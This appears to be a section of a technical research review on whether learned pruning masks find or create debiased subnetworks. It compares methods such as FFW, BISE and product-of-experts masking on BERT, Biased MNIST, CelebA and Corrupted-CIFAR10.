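These masks prune a much smaller share of weights than the ones for image networks. Meissner and colleagues don't report overall sparsity, but they plot one mask's pruning rates by layer and type of weight matrix, and these range from roughly 2% to 10%. If the other masks are similar, switching off a small fraction of BERT's weights is enough to gain several points on HANS.

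The mask removes more weights from the early layers than from the late ones, and more from the attention modules than from the other linear layers. Meissner and colleagues suggest that attention heads may be important in encoding bias, which would make sense for word overlap, since attention relates words to one another. They also note that late layers are more specific to the task, so the mask might prune them less because pruning them may do more damage. Comparing this mask with the one learned with the ordinary loss would help show whether the pattern reflects where bias is encoded or just where BERT tolerates pruning.

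### Switching the mask on and off

The search never changes the model's weights, so a user can apply the mask when the model runs and remove it to recover the original model exactly. The same finetuned BERT can also be used with several masks, such as one for word overlap and one for negation. A mask with one bit for each of the 84 million weights in BERT's transformer layers takes up 10.5 megabytes, compared with 440 megabytes for a second copy of the full model, which has 110 million weights at four bytes each.

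Meissner and colleagues propose using the masks conditionally. This is useful because the masks lower accuracy on MNLI by 1.5 to 2.5 points, so someone who expects ordinary sentences might prefer the original model. But it is difficult to know which kind of input to expect, and they evaluated each mask only separately, on a whole test set. They didn't test a rule for choosing a mask for each input, or what happens when two masks apply at once. Combining masks could remove both shortcuts, or it could remove too many weights that the task needs. The masks also save little computation, because they are unstructured and remove few weights.

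### Three ways to get a subnetwork from BERT

Liu and colleagues want models that are small as well as robust, so they fix the sparsity in advance and test levels of up to 90%. They obtain subnetworks in three ways:

1. Finetune BERT on the task, then prune it. When they learn the mask, the finetuned weights stay frozen.
2. Find a mask using the finetuned BERT, reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values and finetune the subnetwork. This follows the lottery-ticket procedure.
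3. Learn a mask directly over the pretrained weights and never finetune them.

The masks are learned using real-valued scores and a straight-through estimator. At the start, the mask removes the smallest weights in each matrix. During the search, the threshold is adjusted so that every matrix keeps the same share of its weights. This prevents the uneven pruning across layers that Meissner and colleagues observed.

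The bias model is a linear classifier with hand-made features. For word overlap, three features record whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, whether the hypothesis appears in the premise as one continuous string, and what percentage of the hypothesis words the premise contains. Two more measure how similar the words are in meaning. This approach doesn't require labels for individual pairs, but whoever writes the features must know the shortcut well enough to describe it.

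Liu and colleagues mainly use the product-of-experts loss. It multiplies the probabilities of the main model, $p_m$, by those of the bias model, $p_b$, and rescales them to add up to 1. For the correct label $c$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{p_m(c)\,p_b(c)}{\sum_k p_m(k)\,p_b(k)}.$$

Suppose two sentences share all their words, and the bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined probabilities are the same as the bias model's. The loss is then only 0.22 if the right answer is entailment, because the bias model already favours it, but 2.30 if the right answer is neutral. For the combined prediction to be neutral, the main model must give neutral more than eight times the probability it gives entailment. Relearning the shortcut therefore reduces the loss a little, while learning to recognise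 exceptions reduces it a lot. At test time, the main model is used without the bias model.

### Accuracy at different sparsities

Liu and colleagues learn masks over finetuned BERT-base and find subnetworks at 20% to 70% sparsity that do better than ordinary BERT on the challenge sets and keep at least 95% of its accuracy on standard data. On MNLI, where BERT-base scores about 84%, that allows a loss of about four points. Masks learned with ordinary cross-entropy slightly improve accuracy on HANS and PAWS, and masks learned with product of experts improve it more. Starting from a BERT already finetuned with debiasing gives no further advantage.

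They also tested BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. All the masks in the next table use product of experts over frozen weights from ordinary finetuning.

| Network | BERT-large, MNLI (%) | BERT-large, HANS (%) | RoBERTa-base, HANS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full, ordinary finetuning | 86.84 | 69.44 | 68.33 |
| Full, product-of-experts finetuning | 86.25 | 76.27 | 76.15 |
| Mask, 50% removed | 85.47 | 75.40 | 75.17 |
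| Mask, 70% removed from the start | 77.54 | 60.19 | 68.63 |
| Mask, rising from 50% to 70% removed | 84.83 | 70.18 | 71.95 |

At 50% sparsity, the mask gives both models 87% of the HANS improvement they get from finetuning the whole network. RoBERTa loses 1.74 points on MNLI. Used as is, these subnetworks are still much less accurate on HANS than on MNLI, and at 70% sparsity most or all of the improvement disappears. BERT-large's results at 70% also vary widely because some searches fail. Raising the sparsity gradually makes the searches more reliable.

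At 90% sparsity, BERT-base's accuracy drops to 72.09% on MNLI and 52.56% on HANS, with the HANS score barely above constant guessing. Raising the sparsity gradually from 70% to 90% improves MNLI accuracy to 76.84%.

High scores on the PAWS challenge set can be misleading. Only 28.2% of the pairs in its Quora portion are duplicates, but a biased model labels most of them as duplicates, so a network that has lost the ability to do the task can score higher than a biased but working one. Among the 90% sparse subnetworks, the one with the lowest score on ordinary Quora questions (71.64) has the highest score on this part of PAWS (55.70). Liu and colleagues therefore discount any gain on a challenge set that comes with a large loss on standard data.

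Challenge results shaped one rule of the search, although the search doesn't use challenge data to choose its final mask. Liu and colleagues noticed that standard accuracy peaked early, at low sparsity, when the mask still did badly on the challenge sets. They therefore consider only masks from the last 30% of the search, a rule that someone without a challenge set would have had no reason to adopt.

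Subnetworks reset to their pretrained weights and then finetuned in the ordinary way are also less biased than the full BERT finetuned the same way. But they do clearly better on the challenge sets when finetuned with product of experts, so their structure only partly prevents them from relearning the shortcut. This agrees with the retraining results of Zhang and colleagues on coloured digits.

The third approach, learning a mask over the pretrained BERT, also works. When Liu and colleagues do this with product of experts, the subnetworks at up to 50% sparsity perform comparably to the full model finetuned with that loss, so choosing which of 84 million weights to keep can replace finetuning. Masks over the finetuned weights still do better overall, but the finetuning doesn't have to finish. On MNLI, a mask search that began 55% of the way through finetuning was competitive with one that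 began at the end. A search that began from the pretrained weights improved more slowly and ended with lower accuracy, especially on HANS.

### An upper limit from searching with challenge data

To see how good a subnetwork could be, Liu and colleagues added challenge data to the search, as Zhang and colleagues did in their oracle for images. For language inference, they combined MNLI with the 30,000 training pairs of HANS and tested on HANS's separate evaluation pairs. Masks over the finetuned BERT reached nearly 100% on HANS at sparsities from 20% to 70%, with MNLI accuracy close to the full model's. Subnetworks that they reset and finetuned on MNLI alone reached nearly 90% on HANS at 50% sparsity.

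Liu and colleagues conclude that even a biased BERT contains almost unbiased subnetworks. HANS is an easy test of this claim, because its training and evaluation pairs share a limited number of sentence templates. A mask could reach 100% accuracy by fitting those templates without getting better at inference in general. On PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric, the same procedure substantially narrows the gap to standard accuracy but doesn't close it. For the FEVER-Symmetric search, Liu and colleagues had only 708 challenge examples, which they copied ten times. As with the image oracle, there is no comparison with a full network finetuned on the same data.

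### What each search knew and whether the weights changed

The two papers differ in how much information about the shortcut the mask search used, and only Liu and colleagues trained any weights after choosing a mask.

| Search | Information about the shortcut | Weights when tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meissner and colleagues, weak bias models | None specific to the shortcut | As finetuned |
| Meissner and colleagues, hypothesis-only model | The shortcut is in the hypothesis | As finetuned |
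| Liu and colleagues, mask after finetuning | Features that measure the shortcut | As finetuned |
| Liu and colleagues, lottery-ticket procedure | Features that measure the shortcut | Reset, then finetuned |
| Liu and colleagues, mask without finetuning | Features that measure the shortcut | As pretrained |
| Liu and colleagues, upper limit | Labelled challenge examples | One version for each of the three procedures |

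Knowing the shortcut in detail had no obvious advantage. Meissner and colleagues gained 6.7 points on HANS with a bias model trained on too little data, while Liu and colleagues gained 6.0 points on BERT-large and 6.8 on RoBERTa-base with features designed to measure overlap. The models and sparsities differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Labelled challenge examples made a much larger difference, at least on HANS.

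### Larger language models

All these results concern encoder models, which turn a text into representations for a classifier and don't generate text. BERT-base has less than 2% as many weights as a language model with seven or eight billion. I found no paper from 2025 or 2026 in which a mask search removes a classification shortcut from a larger language model, although one may exist.

The closest case is Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*. They prune neurons from models with seven or eight billion weights to improve their answers to multiple-choice questions. Their method scores each neuron and does not learn a mask. If $M$ is the model's score for its preferred answer and $\hat{w}_j$ is the weight of neuron $j$, the neuron's own score is

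$$\hat{w}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\alpha \hat{w}_j)}{\partial w_j}\, d\alpha = M(\hat{w}_j) - M(0).$$

Ali and colleagues score each neuron by how much the model's support for its preferred answer would fall if the neuron were off. They then try removing the highest-scoring neurons from one layer at a time, in steps of 5%, and keep the version with the best accuracy. On Llama 2 with seven billion weights, this raises accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 44.90% to 49.68%. Pruning neurons at random generally doesn't improve accuracy.

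The same examples, about ten of them, serve both to score the neurons and to choose the layer and percentage to prune. In a model with 32 layers, at least 256 pruned versions are compared on a test whose results come in steps of ten percentage points. Choosing the layer and percentage also requires the correct answers, although scoring the neurons doesn't. Higher benchmark accuracy doesn't show that the pruned neurons carried a shortcut, since they could have interfered with the task in other ways. A challenge set like HANS would test more directly for reliance on a shortcut.

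Other work on models of this size has different aims. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) masks the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to bring out a chosen personality type, and accuracy on MMLU falls only from 37.8% to 36.9% or 36.2%, depending on the pruning method. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025), the "shortcut" is memorised test material, from benchmark questions that models saw during training. Patching 5,000 neurons, about 1% of the total, lowered a contaminated model's accuracy to roughly that of an uncontaminated one.

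*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models still use shortcuts in classification. Its method, like a removable mask, works at inference, but it changes the input, not the network. A second model rewrites each text with a different value of the shortcut, and the method takes a weighted average of the predictions. This approaches the accuracy of models finetuned on balanced data and, unlike pruning masks, doesn't require access to the weights.

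## Whether the mask finds a debiased subnetwork or creates one

Some of the masks that Liu and colleagues learned made a pretrained BERT perform a task its weights had never been finetuned for. This raises an objection to the claim that biased networks contain debiased subnetworks. Learning a mask is a kind of training, because the search fits hundreds or millions of switches to labelled data. The masked network's accuracy may come from the search and not from anything the original network had learned.

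Strictly, a mask finds a debiased subnetwork if the full network already computes a debiased answer internally and pruning removes whatever overrides it. A mask creates one if the weights it keeps perform a computation that the full network did not. In an intermediate case, the full network has learned useful features, such as detectors for the strokes of a digit, and the mask assembles them into a classifier.

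### What a large random network contains

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that a large enough network with random weights contains a close imitation of any given target network. Let the target $F$ have $d$ inputs, $l$ layers and $n$ units per layer. Its weights must be bounded: no layer may lengthen the vector it receives, and no weight in a layer with $k$ inputs may exceed $1/\sqrt{k}$. The random network $G$ has $2l$ layers, with weights drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, some mask turns $G$ into a subnetwork $\tilde{G}$ for which

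$$\sup_{\lVert x \rVert \leq 1} \left|\tilde{G}(x) - F(x)\right| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The width that $G$ needs is polynomial in $d$, $n$, $l$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$.

The proof starts with one connection in the target, which multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $w$. Both networks use units that output $[a]_+ = \max(a, 0)$, and any product can be split into two such parts:

$$wx = [wx]_+ - [-wx]_+.$$

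A random hidden unit with input weight $W$ and output weight $u$ contributes $u[Wx]_+$ once the mask cuts all its other inputs. If $u$ is positive and $uW$ happens to be close to $w$, the unit reproduces the first part. A second unit with a negative $u$ can reproduce the other part in the same way. The mask keeps the units that happen to fit and removes the rest.

Good matches are rare, so the random network must be wide. Suppose the target unit has ten inputs, one of its weights is 0.3 and the permitted error is 0.2. Each product must then be within 0.01 of its target. About one random unit in 166 meets this condition for the first part of the weight 0.3, so a 99% chance of a match requires about 760 random units. Approximating a single unit with ten weights therefore requires hundreds of hidden units, although the mask discards almost all of them. $G$ is twice as deep as the target network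 because each target layer requires two random layers.

The theorem applies equally to a target that uses only a digit's shape and to one that uses only the background colour, so a wide enough random network contains subnetworks that approximate both. The existence of a debiased subnetwork is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the network learned anything about shape during training.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover the networks in the mask experiments. The Biased MNIST network has 531,210 weights, far too few under this construction to contain an imitation of another network its size. Even when a suitable subnetwork exists, a search may not find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding the best weight mask for every data distribution.

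Malach and colleagues also show that masks over whole units are much weaker than masks over individual weights. In a random network with one hidden layer, choosing which units to keep is only as powerful as keeping them all and training the output weights. Neither method can efficiently imitate even a single unit of the kind described above. When a mask extracts a debiased subnetwork from a trained network, it is therefore better evidence that the subnetwork was already there if the mask removes whole units than if it removes individual weights, though this result covers only networks with one hidden layer.

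### Fair masks over untrained networks

Tang, Yao and colleagues searched for such subnetworks in practice in *Fair Scratch Tickets*. They left the random weights of a ResNet-18 untrained and learned a score for each weight on CelebA and on LFW, another collection of face photographs. The mask kept the highest-scoring 10% of weights in each layer. In some experiments, the loss combined accuracy with a penalty for unfairness between men and women. Others used an auxiliary classifier that tried to predict gender. They report that the masked random networks balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as full networks trained with the same fairness methods.

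A network of ordinary size can thus contain a fair subnetwork before training. Tang and colleagues also cite later proofs that need much less extra width than Malach and colleagues' theorem, and one that extends the theorem to convolutional networks.

But "fair" here doesn't mean free of shortcuts. The main experiments measure demographic parity, the difference between the shares of women and men that the network labels as, for example, blond:

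$$P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid \text{woman}) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid \text{man}).$$

In CelebA's training photographs, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. If a classifier was always right, the rates at which it labelled women and men blond would differ by about 22 percentage points, and a network could eliminate this difference only by making mistakes. Tang and colleagues also compared how often the network recognises blond women and blond men, which is closer to what worst-group accuracy measures.

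Their theoretical argument is that if a subnetwork's outputs stay within $\varepsilon$ of those of a fair, accurate classifier, the two can disagree only on samples near the decision boundary. If few samples are near it, the subnetwork is nearly as fair and accurate as the classifier. The published condition uses the share of all samples that are near the boundary, but it should use the share within each gender, because demographic parity compares rates within each gender. The same argument would also show that a random network contains unfair subnetworks.

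### Masks learned at different stages of training

If FFW's search could create a digit classifier from any weights, it should also work on a barely trained network. Nahon and colleagues tested this on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99 by stopping ordinary training at several points, freezing the weights and running the search. The figures are percentages over three random seeds, and one epoch has 600 batches.

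| Training before the search | Vanilla: digit | Masked: digit | Masked: colour (head) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 batches | 9.65 ± 0.24 | 9.71 ± 0.68 | 9.98 |
| 100 batches | 10.06 ± 0.16 | 11.16 ± 0.33 | 10.03 |
| Half an epoch | 9.97 ± 0.01 | 10.30 ± 0.91 | 10.02 |
| 1 epoch | 9.96 ± 0.01 | 12.42 ± 2.86 | 13.48 |
| 10 epochs | 16.68 ± 3.25 | 46.39 ± 18.70 | 23.81 |
| 40 epochs | 89.34 ± 0.45 | 97.96 ± 0.30 | 15.81 |

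After ten batches the weights are probably still close to their random starting values, and the masked network stays at chance. Every search used balanced, labelled images, so the balanced data alone can't explain the later success. The study shows that, for this architecture, the success of FFW's search as Nahon and colleagues ran it depends on the network's training. The search also appears to have used unstructured masks, which have the most freedom to create a debiased subnetwork rather than find one.

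The ten-epoch result is the strongest evidence that the mask finds a debiased subnetwork rather than creates one. After ten epochs, the vanilla model is only slightly better than chance, but masking almost triples its accuracy. The network had evidently learned something about shape that barely affected its predictions. FFW's failure at ρ = 0.999 also fits this explanation, since the vanilla model there was fully trained, but on data with very few exceptions to the shortcut.

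The study leaves open whether a good mask exists in the barely trained network. FFW masks only the encoder, so the early searches had to work with an almost untrained final classifier. Each phase of the search also ends when validation performance levels off, so a search on a network that starts at chance may stop before it makes any progress. Tang and colleagues succeeded with a random ResNet-18, which suggests that a different search over a larger network might have worked.

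The ten-epoch result also does not show whether the network already contained a complete shape classifier or only shape features that the mask assembled into one. The size of the gain is very uncertain too, given the spread of 18.7 points across three seeds.

The source of the useful features is less clear for the larger networks. For CelebA and Corrupted-CIFAR10, Nahon and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.99, structured FFW removes only 2.33% of the weights and raises accuracy from 23.90% to 57.92%. The pruning is concentrated in the first few layers, and Nahon and colleagues suggest that the corruptions are easy to remove. The features that recognise objects may come mostly from ImageNet, in which case the mask recovers features that the network had before the biased training and kept through it. Repeating the study of training stages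 on this network would help show how much comes from ImageNet and how much from the biased training.

### Ordinary pruning and rare groups

Studies of ordinary compression mostly count against another explanation, that pruning reduces bias by itself, perhaps because a smaller network has less room for shortcuts. De Moura Matos and colleagues review work in which pruned networks match the full network's overall accuracy but do worse on under-represented or complex classes and groups. Other studies they cite find that pruned networks are more sensitive to changes in the data. Tang and colleagues warn that compression can introduce or worsen unfairness. Overall accuracy can hide this harm when the affected group is as rare as CelebA's blond men.

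In Nahon and colleagues' magnitude-pruning control, the network lost the real feature before the shortcut, and magnitude pruning showed no gain over the vanilla model in the comparison with BISE. However, Nahon and colleagues also cite work in which pruning produced more robust networks, and they describe the question as open.

Pruning alone therefore can't explain the large gains from learned masks. The choice of which weights to remove must depend on the loss and data used in the search. But a mask that creates a new classifier would depend on the same information, so this doesn't settle whether the mask finds a debiased subnetwork or creates one.

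### How removing weights can add a feature

Although a mask only removes weights, it can create a feature detector by making a unit respond to something it previously ignored. Suppose a signal for a vertical stroke reaches a hidden unit by two routes, with weights of 0.6 and −0.6. The two contributions cancel, so the unit doesn't respond to the stroke. If a mask removes the negative weight, the existing weight of 0.6 makes the unit a stroke detector, which it wasn't in the trained network.

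In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) observed this kind of effect in small networks that evaluate logical formulas. Each formula is true if all four variables in at least one group are true. Because the task is simple, they could identify which variables each hidden unit combined. In one representative run, they made a mask from the largest 25% of the trained weights in the first layer and measured accuracy at each stage.

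| Network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full network after training | 0.978 |
| Trained weights, masked | 0.725 |
| Starting weights, masked, no retraining | 0.856 |
| Starting weights, masked, then retrained | 0.963 |

The mask works better on the untrained starting weights than on the trained weights it came from. Applying it to the starting weights also increases the number of units with the patterns needed to detect a group of variables. Those patterns were not in the full starting network, so in this case masking created them. The mask still carries information from training, because the trained weights determined which connections it kept.

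After retraining, the sparse network was almost as accurate as the full one but had its detectors in different places. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a winning ticket preserves a family of promising locations for features rather than a particular set of weights. They caution that they studied small networks computing Boolean formulas. The study also involved no shortcuts or learned masks, so it shows that masking can create features but doesn't show that debiasing masks do so.

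### Controls that would separate finding from creating

Four controls would help, and researchers have run each of them only in part or in a related setting.

| Control | Result that would favour finding | Closest experiment so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same search on random weights | The search fails | FFW after ten batches of training |
| Few switches | The search still succeeds | BISE and structured FFW |
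| Overlap of masks across seeds | Repeated searches keep the same weights | Csordás and colleagues, for ordinary tasks |
| Transfer to a new shortcut | The subnetwork stays accurate | Zhang and colleagues, after retraining |

A fair search on random weights would use the network's own initial weights and the same balanced images as the search on the trained network. It would also need a fixed minimum length, several penalty strengths including zero, and a trainable final classifier. Without these changes, a failure could come from the search procedure instead of the weights.

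Limiting the number of switches makes it harder for a search to succeed by chance. Suppose a network's predictions had no relation to the digits. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all $2^K$ masks at once, then implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the best mask beats chance on $n$ search images by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With BISE's 240 switches, FFW's 36,000 balanced images and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is less than five percentage points. With 531,210 switches, it exceeds 100 points, so it sets no limit. Structured FFW gained 46 points at ρ = 0.997, so chance fitting can't explain its success. The units it kept must have carried information about digits. But random units also carry some of that information, so the most useful experiment would combine this control with the previous one by learning a structured mask over random weights.

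Overlap between masks has to be judged against a suitable baseline. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) trained and pruned networks five times from each of five sets of starting weights, with the training data in a different random order each time. Winning tickets from the same starting weights overlapped about as much as random masks would. For example, on a clothing dataset with 80% of the weights pruned, the overlap in most layers was scattered around the 10% expected by chance. The tickets also produced different outputs, so they weren't the same network with its units rearranged.

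By contrast, Csordás and colleagues found 93% overlap between pairs of masks for the same task. Two random masks would overlap that much only if each kept about 96% of the weights. The difference is that Csordás and colleagues searched the same trained weights twice, whereas Grosse and Backes retrained the weights for each ticket. Debiasing masks should also be compared over the same frozen weights, but Nahon and colleagues report only accuracy and sparsity across seeds.

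High overlap between masks would not be enough to show that they find an existing subnetwork. When Grosse and Backes fixed part of the randomness in training, tickets overlapped more than expected by chance even when the networks had trained on different datasets. Two debiasing masks would therefore need to overlap more with each other than with a mask for an unrelated task. Low overlap wouldn't rule out an existing subnetwork either, because a network may contain several subnetworks that do the same thing. *Disentangled Lottery Tickets* (Nasif, Jahin and Mridha, 2025) proposes comparing the internal representations of subnetworks as well as their masks, but it describes planned experiments and has no results yet.

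A transfer test should use backgrounds that appeared in neither the training data nor the mask search, such as new colours or patterns. The subnetwork should stay about as accurate as a network trained on unbiased data if the mask exposes a shape classifier, but do worse if the mask merely suppresses the ten colours used earlier. Zhang and colleagues changed the pairing of colours and digits and saw only a small drop in accuracy, but they retrained the weights before testing. Tang and colleagues report that their fair masks transfer between face datasets, but gender is the sensitive attribute in both, so this doesn't test a new shortcut.

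Nahon and colleagues describe the pruned architecture as incapable of learning a specific bias. Testing that would require retraining the masked network on biased data, but they kept the weights frozen in their reported experiments. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their subnetworks on biased digits, accuracy stayed well below that of a network trained on unbiased data, so those masks did not fully prevent the network from relying on the shortcut.

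## How much group information the searches need, compared with flagging units by inspection

The search needs evidence that the shortcut is unreliable, whether the mask finds a debiased subnetwork or creates one. The vision methods get this evidence from different sources. FFW gets the most and has by far the best as-is results on Corrupted-CIFAR10, although differences in procedure probably explain part of its lead. Someone with balanced, labelled data could instead retrain only the network's last layer, and someone who knows only which concept is unwanted could look for the units that respond to it and remove them.

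### What each search receives

All the methods in this table use target labels. A dash means that the procedure has no separate step for choosing a mask.

| Method | Mask training | Mask selection | Later weight training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle search | Test-like images | – | None, or biased images |
| MRM | Biased images | – | Biased images |
| FFW | Balanced images with bias labels | Balanced validation images | None |
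| BISE | Biased images with bias labels | Unbiased validation images (none for the last mask) | None, or the same images and labels |
| BISE with guessed labels | Biased images, with groups guessed by a briefly trained network | As for BISE | None |
| DCWP | Biased images, with exceptions guessed from a biased network's errors | – | The same images and guesses |
| PruSC | A small subset of the biased images, chosen by clustering | – | The same subset |

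The table leaves out group information that enters through the methods' settings. For two datasets, for example, DCWP's loss weights depend on the bias rate, and the evidence for PruSC's default pruning ratio comes from worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

It also matters whether a search needs bias-conflicting samples to be labelled or only present. Park and colleagues object that the search of Zhang and colleagues requires enough true bias-conflicting samples. The oracle search gets many of these from data resembling the test set, but MRM has only the few in the training set and no labels to identify them. DCWP and PruSC also depend on bias-conflicting samples in the training set, but are designed to find them.

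### Counting exceptions and labels

At ρ = 0.99, about 600 of the 60,000 training images in Biased MNIST are bias-conflicting. FFW learns its mask from 36,000 balanced images, about 32,400 of which are bias-conflicting because the ten colours are equally common. This is 54 times as many as a search on the biased set would use. At ρ = 0.997, the biased set has only 180 bias-conflicting images, so FFW uses 180 times as many.

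BISE uses 60,000 bias labels, more than the 36,000 FFW uses for mask training. But bias-conflicting images are harder to get than labels. To collect 32,400 of them from a source with a bias rate of 0.99, someone would have to look through about 3.24 million images. Synthetic digits don't require this search, because the experimenter can paint new backgrounds.

A balanced subset of the original training set would be far smaller. It could include all 600 exceptions but only 67 bias-aligned images, 667 in total. Nahon and colleagues don't vary the size of FFW's balanced set, so their results don't show whether 667 images would be enough. BISE works with the same 600 exceptions, and its weighted loss has an effective sample size of 741, close to the size of this subset.

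MNIST also has only 70,000 digits, so if neither the biased nor the balanced set of 60,000 repeats a digit, the two sets share at least 50,000. The vanilla model has then already trained on most of the shapes in FFW's test split, usually with a different background colour. This may make FFW's scores slightly high compared with those of other methods, but it doesn't affect the comparison between FFW and its own vanilla model, since both are tested on the same images.

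Using balanced data doesn't guarantee a better mask. On CelebA, BISE's last mask reaches 90.1% without any balanced images, while structured FFW reaches 86.95% with them. The vanilla models differ, but sample size may also contribute to the gap. CelebA's training set has over 73,000 bias-conflicting photographs, mostly of dark-haired women, and BISE can use all of them. A set with four equal groups can contain at most 5,548 photographs because there are so few blond men.

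### Corrupted-CIFAR10 with and without balanced data

The contrast between the methods is clearest on Corrupted-CIFAR10. FFW and BISE both start from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and mask whole units. At ρ = 0.995, the training set has about 250 bias-conflicting images if it uses all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images. FFW probably learned its mask from 6,000 balanced images, of which about 5,400 would be bias-conflicting. The table gives unbiased accuracy (%).

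| Method | ρ = 0.995 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.98 | ρ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFW's vanilla model | 20.50 | 23.90 | 29.92 | 43.03 |
| Structured FFW | 52.02 | 57.92 | 59.20 | 60.97 |
| BISE's vanilla model | 22.03 | 26.89 | 33.42 | 47.18 |
| BISE, last mask | 21.94 | 23.14 | 42.80 | 55.38 |
| BISE plus finetuning | 34.18 | 42.44 | 50.53 | 57.22 |

At ρ = 0.995, FFW's mask adds 31.5 points to its vanilla model, while BISE's mask adds nothing. Even after finetuning, BISE is almost 18 points behind FFW. Without finetuning, the gap between the two masks narrows to less than six points at ρ = 0.95, where the biased set has ten times as many exceptions to the spurious correlation. We would expect this if BISE fails at the higher bias rates because it has too few exceptions to learn from.

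But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balanced data, because the two searches also remove very different amounts of the network. At ρ = 0.99, FFW removes 2.33% of the weights and BISE removes 92.2%. De Moura Matos and colleagues had no validation set for this dataset, so they report only the last mask, and their last mask on CivilComments had pruned well past the best point. FFW ends each phase of its search when performance on balanced validation images levels off, so some of its advantage may come from stopping at the right time. BISE's results at ρ = 0.99 also vary by 11.4 points across three seeds.

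The images in FFW's balanced set may also help because they are new combinations of object and corruption. BISE trains its mask on the same images that its vanilla model was trained on for 200 epochs. If the vanilla model memorised the exceptions among them, weighting those exceptions heavily may have little effect on the mask. Training BISE's mask on a second biased set that the vanilla model was not trained on would test this, since the exceptions would be new but no more numerous. The two methods also use different penalty strengths and gates, and only BISE weights the groups.

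De Moura Matos and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison by running FFW on biased digits at ρ = 0.99. FFW scored 80.6%, about 17 points below what Nahon and colleagues report with balanced digits. The vanilla models in the two experiments have similar accuracy (88.9% and 88.46%), so most of the drop probably comes from the data. However, BISE reaches 96.1% on the same biased digits, so FFW's dependence on balanced data must come partly from the way it searches. BISE's group weights account for about 5 of the 15.5 points between the two methods, since BISE still reaches 91.1% without them. Other differences, such as the penalty strength and the gates, may account for the rest. Running BISE on balanced images from Corrupted-CIFAR10, with everything else unchanged, would show more directly how much balanced data helps on that dataset.

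True bias labels, as opposed to balanced data, seem to help little on Corrupted-CIFAR10. BISE with finetuning uses true labels, while DCWP relies on guesses about which samples are exceptions, yet BISE is 1.7 points behind DCWP at the highest bias rate and only 0.9 to 1.5 points ahead at the others. However, the guesses are unusually accurate on this dataset because the corruptions are easy to learn, and the methods also differ in that DCWP prunes single weights while BISE prunes units. The similar results suggest that both methods are limited by the number of exceptions rather than by uncertainty about which samples they are.

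FFW's masks also aren't always better than training without group labels. Nahon and colleagues write that FFW surpasses the state of the art on Corrupted-CIFAR10, and at ρ = 0.995 it beats the next-best method in their table, uLA from *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, by 17.6 points. But uLA is more accurate at the other three rates, with 62.49%, 63.88% and 74.49%, and at ρ = 0.95 it leads FFW by 13.5 points. FFW's accuracy rises by only three points between ρ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, so balanced data may stop helping once the mask uses the frozen features as well as it can.

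### Flagging units by what they respond to

Dissection-flagged pruning chooses units by inspection and doesn't learn a mask. It has four steps:

1. Collect images with concept labels, such as "grass" or "coloured patch", and run them through the trained network.
2. Match each unit to the concept that best fits its strong responses.
3. Have a person decide which concept is unwanted.
4. Remove the units that match it.

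A common way to score a match is to divide the overlap between two sets by their union. If $A$ contains the images that strongly activate a unit and $C$ the images that show the concept, the score is

$$\frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}.$$

Suppose 200 skin images strongly activate a unit, 300 images contain a coloured patch, and 150 images are in both sets. The score is 150/350, or 0.43. If the patches are outlined, the same calculation can use image regions instead of whole images, which distinguishes a unit that detects patches from one that detects something that often appears beside them.

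The calculation uses no target labels, so it can rank units without any group labels. In a dataset like ISIC, whose training images include no malignant lesion with a patch, someone could find the patch detectors using benign images alone, but FFW would need malignant images with patches for its balanced set.

Concept labels are still a kind of bias label, because labelling an image "patch" records its bias attribute. But fewer are needed, since they can come from a separate, smaller collection and don't have to cover every combination of class and attribute.

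The person in the third step also has to know the shortcut and be able to name it. Le and colleagues point out that networks can rely on frequency components of images, which people can't see. No one is likely to have labelled images for such a shortcut. PruSC and DCWP don't require anyone to name the shortcut, though both can fail if their clusters or guesses miss it.

Ranking units by overlap score doesn't determine how many to remove. A score of 0.43 measures how well a unit matches patches, but not whether removing the unit would help or harm the classifier. BISE, by contrast, has a natural cut-off at zero, because the search pushes scores above or below zero according to their effect on the loss. On Biased MNIST, accuracy peaked close to that cut-off.

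Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor way to choose the cut-off, because the shortcut also works on validation data with the same bias. In the four-feature example from the start of the report, removing one shortcut lowers the training error but removing a second raises it. Someone guided by that error would stop after one, leaving a model that errs 25% of the time when the shortcuts are random. Group labels on validation data would avoid this mistake, so dissection-flagged pruning may need them to choose the cut-off, even though it can rank units without them.

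A unit's response to a concept also doesn't show how the network uses that unit. A unit may detect background colour without affecting the digit prediction, so removing it would achieve nothing. Another may respond to both colour and shape, so removing it could damage digit recognition. A learned mask takes into account how removing units affects the task. For example, BISE's search on Biased MNIST left much of the colour information in place, while a rule that removed every colour detector might have pruned much more.

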